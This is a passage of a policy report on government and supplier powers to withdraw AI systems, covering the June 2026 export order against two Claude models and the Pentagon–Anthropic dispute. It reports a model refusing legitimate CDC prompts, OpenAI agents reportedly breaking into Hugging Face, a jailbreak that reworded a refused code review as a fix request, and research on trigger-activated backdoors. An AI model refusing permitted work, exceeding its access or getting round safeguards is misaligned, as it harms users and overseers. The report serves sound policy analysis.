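The order goes to the bank, and TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third party providers under DORA* stresses that the bank remains responsible. The overseer can fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day that it withholds information or resists an inspection, for up to six months. It can't impose that fine on a supplier for ignoring the recommendation, but it can make the refusal public. So a supplier that won't fix its product can keep selling it until supervisors have dealt with its customers,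 and the procedure could take four months or more. No supervisor is publicly known to have ordered a suspension under Article 42.

### Emergency regulations in Britain

The UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is much broader. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the government can make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption of health services or communications. Normally the King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister may make them if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations could presumably require a hospital, a data-centre company or an AI supplier in the UK to stop a system.

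The safeguards are also stronger than those in most of the American laws. The need must be urgent, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak to meet it. The regulations must be in "due proportion" to the emergency, so ministers would have to consider the callers as well as the patients who might receive wrong doses. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses approve them, but the government can then make new ones. They can't amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes or create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison, and a court can strike them down.

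No government has used this part of the Act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new statute instead. A minister might hesitate to be the first to use it over a fault in ambulance software. Separate proposals would give the British government a specific power over data centres.

### What remains out of reach

The clearest gap is in the United States. If an American company supplies a faulty model to local ambulance services in peacetime, none of the federal powers described here clearly lets an official order the company to withdraw it or the services to stop using it. CISA and OMB can give orders only to federal agencies, IEEPA requires a foreign threat, and the emergency powers in the Federal Power Act concern electricity. State governors have emergency powers, the FDA can act if the software counts as a medical device, and a court can issue an injunction.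 But if forty services in different states used the same faulty model, officials might have to persuade each one separately or rely on the supplier to cooperate.

The powers also tend to be either fast or careful about the disruption that removal causes. CISA allowed less than a day to remove SolarWinds, while DORA requires supervisors to consider continuity, but the process can take months. This tradeoff seems avoidable. If every embedded AI system had an exit plan, a government could give one official the power to order a shutdown within hours, and that official would already have an estimate of the disruption.

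| Power | Who orders it | Trigger | Must they weigh removal cost? | How long it lasts | Used? | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706 (US) | President | War or threat of war; for radio, also other emergencies | No | Wires: up to six months after the war or threat; radio: no fixed limit | Radio, 1941 | Network owners, perhaps AI suppliers |
| SOP 303 (US) | State or federal security officials | Crisis such as a bomb threat | Unknown | Until no longer needed | No confirmed use | Phone companies |
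| CISA directive (US) | CISA's director | Serious threat to an agency's information security | Partly: least intrusive means | Shortest practicable time | 2020, 2024 and others | Civilian federal agencies and their contractors |
| IEEPA (US) | President, often through a department | Extraordinary foreign threat | No | One year, renewable | Yes, including Kaspersky | Suppliers and customers with a foreign link |
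| Defense Production Act (US) | President | National defence need | Only in limited cases | Set by the order | Yes, mainly to speed up production | Suppliers |
| OMB memorandum (US) | The agency using the AI | Missing safety practices | Through waivers | Until the use complies | Unclear | Federal agencies |
| AI Act, systems (EU) | National authority | Broken rules or a remaining danger | Partly: proportionality | No fixed limit | No known recall | Suppliers and operators |
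| AI Act, models (EU) | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Partly: proportionality | No fixed limit | No known withdrawal | Model suppliers |
| DORA, Article 42 (EU) | Financial supervisor | Risk that supplier and bank leave unaddressed | Yes | Until the risk is addressed | No known suspension | Banks and other financial firms |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Serious, urgent emergency that other laws can't meet | Partly: due proportion | 30 days, or less without Parliament's approval | Never | Almost anyone in the UK |

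## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export-control law to make an American company withdraw two AI models. The models were three days old, so hardly any service can have depended on them, but the order is the clearest case so far of a government forcing a supplier to take a leading AI model out of use.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

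Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organizations that defend computer networks. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* puts the number of these organizations at 150. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

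Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a *jailbreak*, a way around some of those safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent the same day, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

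Officials spent about the next 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. Anthropic didn't comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that took effect immediately. "Until further notice" (quoted in News Times, 2026), the company needed a license to export either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

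Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and used export controls to take the models away from Americans too. That seems plausible, since officials had demanded complete removal by phone four hours earlier.

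Access came back in stages. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and on June 26 Lutnick let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed blocked. A June 30 letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks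 more harmless coding requests than before.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can use one to tell a single company privately, without first consulting the public, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

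The rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named no such use and also applied to foreigners from every other country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The order had no end date and would last until BIS changed or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

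Whether any of this was lawful depends largely on what Anthropic "exports" when a foreigner uses its model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities. Controlling the model's weights would fit export law best, because the weights are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when people use a hosted model, so controlling them would affect some foreign employees and no ordinary users. The government could also treat dangerous answers as exports, since the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This would justify barring foreigners from the whole model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers.

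The broadest option is to treat any remote use as an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to some remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay focuses on the word "release". BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user types a question and reads an answer without seeing the weights or the code. If that isn't a release, the department had no authority under this rule to cut off foreigners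 in the United States.

The government could reply that answers do reveal the technology if somebody collects enough of them. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on many of another model's answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation with reverse engineering. People can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. This argument is good but maybe not decisive, because distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing source code.

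One lawsuit gave a court the chance to decide whether export law allowed the order. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government on June 23. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada, who could no longer use Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic was not a party. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. The suit left the export question open. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal theory at least plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay calls its basis "novel and uncertain".

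### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which could let Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. In his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying that the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. An unnamed White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

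Transformer quotes another official, who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak, but it could do little to meet this condition for ending the order, which depended on how well federal agencies protected their networks.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The statement added that the flaws Anthropic had seen the model find were minor and already known, that other public models could find them too, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking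 abilities. On June 30, the company added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could do the same.

If Anthropic is right about the other models, attackers could have used one of them instead, so withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop them. The government might answer that a jailbreak found within three days of launch suggested that worse ones would follow. But Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, so the discovery of one should have raised anyone's estimate of the danger only slightly.

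The main weakness of this defence is that it relies on Anthropic's own tests, although the company showed the research to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris. The researchers had asked Fable 5 to review flawed code for security problems, which it refused to do, and then asked it to fix the code instead. Moussouris concluded that the export controls "harm US cybersecurity", according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. Anthropic may also have handled the government badly. A Lawfare article argues that the company brushed off officials' concerns, although Amodei had reportedly asked them for more time and information. The government hasn't published the evidence outsiders would need to judge.

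### What users lost

The documented loss is that everyone went without Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and the organizations that had Mythos 5 went without it for two weeks or more. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to "hundreds of millions of people", but that seems to describe how many could use it, not how many had started to. No one has published a count of people whose work stopped.

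The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order was meant to reduce a security risk, but it interrupted an ally's work on measuring that risk. It also barred some of the foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the jailbreak, as Rozenshtein had warned it could. Legion's Canadian developers couldn't do their jobs. The company called the harm "existential" in its complaint but dropped the case before a judge could assess that claim.

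The evidence that the order harmed cyber defenders is mostly assertion. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), and dozens warned that it could weaken American defences. Axios also reported that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of US allies, but gave no measurement. These security leaders know the work well and may be right, but the harm would be very hard to trace. If Mythos 5 would have found a flaw in a hospital's software during those two weeks, and a criminal exploits it a year later, nobody will connect the attack to the order.

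No public account of the episode records a death or the failure of an essential service. This is weak evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew an embedded AI system. A hospital could hardly have tested Fable 5, connected it to its records and let its fallback deteriorate in three days. Anthropic's older models also stayed online, so most customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. As with grounding the 737 MAX, the removal probably caused very few deaths, if any, so even a small chance of a deadly cyberattack could have justified the order, provided that the order would have prevented it. If the ambulance region had been running its dispatch on Fable 5 for three years, the same letter would have shut down its control room on a Friday night, with at most a few hours' notice.

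### Who decided, and who could object

Bessent, Lutnick, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and several White House aides took part in the talks, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Lutnick signed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licenses, but this order didn't need their formal agreement. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

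Kessler also told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, researchers there tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. An official could accept that finding and still think the remaining risk too high, but would need other evidence to support that view. Anthropic was also already in court over the Pentagon's separate decision to exclude it, which did not help the government's credibility.

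There is no public sign that anyone estimated the harm that removing the models would cause. The letter allowed no transition period and made no exception for defenders or allied governments. An exception would have been fairly easy for Mythos 5, because Anthropic already had a list of the organizations using it. Lutnick's letter of June 26 made nearly this exception, and also covered the listed organizations' foreign employees. Congress also paid little attention to the harm. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a June 18 letter from four House members of both parties, mentions that hospitals and critical infrastructure increasingly use such models. Its twelve detailed questions cover evidence, legal authority and the conditions for restoring access, but not whether the department had considered the people who would lose the service.

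Anthropic could have applied for a license, but only to BIS, the agency that had just imposed the requirement. Kessler's hearing took place after the models were back online. The order ended through negotiation. No judge or independent body had ruled on the evidence, so Anthropic's main leverage was that the government also wanted a quick settlement.

The government could order another withdrawal. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework for that process in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A hospital choosing a model therefore has no published standard for judging how likely the government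 is to order its withdrawal.

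## The supplier's power to switch off, and the Pentagon dispute over Claude

A supplier can also withdraw a model without any government order. If the supplier of the ambulance region's model decided that dispatch was too dangerous a use, or that the region had broken its terms, it might stop answering the region's requests the same day. Suppliers have already cut armed forces off from parts of a satellite network and a cloud service. The Pentagon gave fear of a similar cut-off as one of its main reasons for removing Claude in 2026.

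### Where a supplier's power comes from

The supplier's legal right to withdraw an AI system comes from its contract with the customer. The contract may let the supplier suspend or end the service, and it usually binds the customer to terms of use or a usage policy that forbids certain uses. To withdraw the system in practice, the supplier also needs technical control, which it has over a hosted model but usually not over an installed copy.

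Training gives suppliers a less obvious kind of control, because a model can refuse a task without anyone at the company deciding to withdraw anything. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the ambulance region's model refused to process calls that mentioned an overdose, the effect on those callers would be much like that of a partial shutdown.

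Leading developers publish safety frameworks that name who decides about dangerous models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave such decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". It also committed the company to replacing a model with a weaker one if nothing else reduced the risk enough. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

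These frameworks mainly cover whether a new model is safe enough to release. They include much less guidance on how to withdraw one that a hospital relies on, and they weren't written for disagreements over what a customer may do with a model, such as the one that started the Pentagon dispute.

### Starlink and Microsoft

SpaceX began supplying Ukraine with terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian troops soon depended on them. In July 2025, Reuters reported that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had ordered staff in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Soldiers lost contact with each other, drones stopped sending pictures, and an attempt to surround Russian troops stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't say which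 parts were wrong.

In the same month, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this. The Ukrainians had thought coverage there was on, but it never had been.

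If Reuters is right about Kherson, Musk cut off coverage that troops were using in battle. Near Crimea, he declined to provide new coverage, which is easier to defend, just as never giving aid is easier to defend than withdrawing it. SpaceX could have avoided much of the trouble near Crimea by telling Ukraine in advance where the coverage ended. In both cases a private individual made a military decision for a country at war, apparently without any published rule about when he could.

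Microsoft acted more slowly and more narrowly. In August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the Israeli military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and in September disabled some storage and AI services for the unit, while other Israeli military customers kept their services.

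By then, the Guardian reported, the unit had already moved the recordings out of the data centre. Microsoft had stopped its own involvement but perhaps not the surveillance. The delay probably also made losing the service less disruptive for the unit. The same weeks of warning that can protect people who depend on a service can also help a customer continue the conduct that the supplier objects to.

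### From a contract dispute to a removal order

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a set of models called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and contractors built Claude into their own products. The department used Claude "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude's usage policy allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

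In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use.

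On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he might declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential, although the first treated it as too dangerous to keep. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

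The department's chief information officer then issued a memo ordering the department's components to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The appeals court dates the memo to March 6, and the California district court dates it to March 5. Only the chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only where "no viable alternative exists".

The exemption rule at least takes account of the harm of removing a system, but only in extreme cases. These are roughly what Shelby calls irreducible dependencies, where the service stops when the AI does. A unit that could do the same work by hand, but would take ten times as long, arguably has a viable alternative and so would not qualify, even if the delay would kill people. The rule also shares a weakness with OMB's waivers, because a unit that never prepared a fallback has the best claim to an exemption. Requiring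 a senior official outside the unit to approve exemptions gives some protection against this.

The department banned Claude as a security risk but required Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months, which Anthropic called contradictory, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The two decisions can be consistent if removing Claude immediately would be very disruptive and the risk during the wait is small. But the department's stated fear was that Anthropic might disable or corrupt Claude during combat, and a supplier willing to do that would have had a strong motive in the months after Hegseth publicly accused it of betrayal. Officials either thought this was unlikely or thought losing Claude at once would be worse. They don't seem to have published an estimate of the likelihood of sabotage or the harm from immediate removal.

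Several civilian agencies didn't wait. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the nuclear weapons agency told teams to pause work that used it. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude and told staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to identify these before the order. The California district court's account doesn't mention any public service that failed as a result, though contractors' trade associations described cancelled contracts and disrupted work.

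### What happened when the 180 days ended

A replacement can't go into use on a classified network the day someone buys it. Cloud companies and the department test each new Claude model before approving it, and a rival's model would presumably need similar tests. That spring, press reports quoted contractors who expected recertification to take months and described military users who were reluctant to give Claude up. Vetting Anthropic for top-secret work had taken 18 months, although a supplier that already had clearance could skip that stage.

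Counting from March 6, the Pentagon's deadline was September 2. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on September 3, according to Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026), which describes the administration as not entirely united on the company.

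The removal was still unfinished on September 11, however, when officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Classified work ran past the original deadline even though the US military had six months' notice, its own resources and a supplier that had offered to help. There seems to be no public count of the exemptions, or of operations that went worse because of the change. It is also unclear how much the lawsuits slowed the work, since a preliminary injunction in March had blocked part of the government's action.

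Switching off a model doesn't remove the code it has written, so some of Claude's influence may remain after the last copy has gone. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that one of the two designations wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. In the ambulance region, someone would have to find out whether the dispatch model had also written the program that the fallback runs on.

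### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memo that justified its designation. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration of March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

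Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch, and the government offered no evidence against this. The California district court found it undisputed that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts either. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but the tool couldn't intervene, and Anthropic didn't receive the scores. The company therefore couldn't enforce its two restrictions by technical means, and would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

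The government then cited a different danger, that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Judge Rita Lin replied that the department tests every version and decides when to install it. Her answer is good but incomplete, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can learn to misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger, and that standard safety training may not remove this behaviour. But the same worry applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind.

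The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, thought the missing kill switch mattered less because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The court wrote that the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". A military that refused all updates would be safe from the supplier's changes but would soon have an outdated model. Judge Gregory Katsas also warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

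These separate risks need different protection. Running an installed copy prevents a remote shutdown. Realistic testing beforehand can find many refusals, like the ones at the health agency. Neither helps if the supplier stops selling new versions, so the customer also needs a second supplier.

### How two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review designations under the newer one, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin ruled for the company on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled against it 2–1. Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

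| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose acts create a risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product and so "deny" its function |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes, the law targets covert, hostile acts | No, only what the supplier does |
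| Did officials need to do more about milder options? | Yes, nothing shows that they considered any | No, they could choose a "clean break" |
| Was this punishment for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was a refused contract term |
| Was the notice fair? | No, Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

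The different wording explains much of this. A company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary planning sabotage, but it may still be a person whose choices could deny the military a function. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. The courts reviewed different acts, since Lin also had to judge Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth had announced these measures in posts attacking the company's ideology, and the government conceded that Hegseth's order had no basis in statute. But Michael's memo was the main justification for both designations, so the judges also seem to have drawn different conclusions from similar evidence. Lin noted that the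 day after the formal determination, Michael told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal, which is odd if Michael really thought the company was a hostile threat.

Henderson, dissenting, disputed the majority's reading of "manipulate". The law lists the word alongside others like "sabotage", so she thought it covered only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of limits that the government dislikes. Under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic must also agree to the Secretary's demands or risk a designation. This seems a serious problem, because every AI developer shapes its models through training. Nearly all of them could therefore qualify as a risk, and the law would do little to limit whom the Secretary may exclude.

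The majority's view has a practical advantage, though, because a defence secretary who expects trouble from a supplier shouldn't have to prove malice before finding another. Lin agreed that the department could choose its vendors, but thought ordinary purchasing rules were enough. Neither ruling seems to have depended on how well the armed forces would manage without Claude. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the supply of "vital AI technology" during a war.

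Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but the Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### Elected officials or the supplier

There is a strong case that elected officials and those who answer to them should control military tools. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they can't remove Musk or Amodei. A supplier also usually knows little about an operation and may not be allowed to know more. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. On September 11, 2001, an urgent order failed partly because it had to pass through too many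 people. Calling a supplier would add another step, and if five suppliers each had their own forbidden uses, a commander might have to make several calls.

This argument shows that armed forces shouldn't rely on a supplier whose terms they can't accept, but not that the supplier must sell on the government's terms, because the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The argument would be much stronger if every capable supplier refused the same use, since the companies would then in effect be setting military policy.

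Part of the case for the supplier's power to switch off is that the supplier may know about faults that others don't. Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposed limits came from understanding how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing how the department runs operations. Such knowledge can matter, as in the 737 MAX case, where Boeing knew about a test pilot's slow reaction and the regulator apparently didn't. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault should be able to do more than send a warning that the customer can ignore. People who would suffer from a mistake by an autonomous weapon have no contract with anyone, and the government itself may carry out some of the conduct that a supplier wants to prevent, such as mass surveillance.

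But the supplier may not know what will happen when the model stops. In the earlier formula, the supplier may have the best estimate of p, the chance of catastrophe, while the operator has the best estimate of C₀, the deaths from immediate removal, so neither should set the time of a shutdown alone. A supplier that fears retaliation may also keep quiet about a fault, which would leave everyone with a worse estimate of p.

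### Notice and orderly transition

A third approach would let either side end the relationship, but only in an orderly way. The supplier would have to give notice, keep the service running on the existing terms during the notice period, and help with the transition. The operator would have to keep a fallback that could be ready before that period ended.

The earlier figures show why this is attractive. If the supplier is leaving over an unpaid bill or a quarrel about terms, cutting off the region's dispatch system tonight leads to 190 more deaths than an orderly removal after 60 days, and prevents no catastrophe. Losing 60 days of income, or serving a customer it dislikes for that long, is a small burden on the supplier by comparison.

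Requiring the same notice would be a mistake if the system were really dangerous, because a catastrophe could happen during the wait. The duty to give notice therefore needs an exception for danger, but a supplier could be tempted to describe any disagreement as a danger. A reasonable compromise would let the supplier immediately disable the function it thinks is dangerous, provided that it tells the operator and the authorizer at the same time. Withdrawing the whole system would require either the authorizer's agreement or the full notice. A supplier without remote access to an installed copy could only warn the operator and the authorizer.

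Starlink is a difficult test for this rule. Musk reportedly feared that Ukrainian advances could provoke a nuclear attack, and a cut-off that required several weeks' notice would have come too late to prevent one. But almost any shutdown looks justified if the person ordering it may assume even a small chance of nuclear war. Under the rule, Musk would have had to persuade a government before cutting off troops in battle, and the US government was much better placed than he was to judge the danger. In Crimea, the rule would have required little more than that SpaceX tell Ukraine where coverage ended.

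The Microsoft case illustrates a different drawback of notice periods, which is that they give a customer time to take the forbidden work elsewhere. A supplier can accept that if it only wants to end its own part in the work, but to protect the people under surveillance, it may need to stop the function without warning and leave the customer's other services running, as the exception would allow.

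The Pentagon and Anthropic came close to following this approach despite their dispute. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a transition, and Hegseth assumed one in his order. Much of the damage Anthropic complained of came from the designation and the boycott, which weren't needed for an orderly change of supplier. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help during the phase-out. A duty to keep serving a customer is fairer if it covers only uses the old contract allowed, so that the government can't use the notice period to obtain what the supplier had refused to sell.

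Suppliers and operators could agree to most of this in a contract without waiting for a new law, although a small ambulance service may have little bargaining power. A contract can't protect the region from a government order that takes effect within hours, as the June order did, or from a supplier that goes bankrupt. The notice period should depend on how long it takes to certify a replacement. For the region, a standard 30-day clause would be about three months too short.

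## Proposed laws that would create a shutdown power

A contract can settle how much notice a supplier gives, but not when a government may order a shutdown. It is unclear under US law when the government could order the shutdown of a faulty American model used in American hospitals, and the June order relied on an export law. During 2026, politicians in Washington, Sacramento and London proposed shutdown powers specifically for AI systems. None had become law by early December.

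The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu (Democrat of California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican of Texas) introduced it in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

A version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) dated ten days before its introduction would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the agency that ordered SolarWinds Orion off federal networks.

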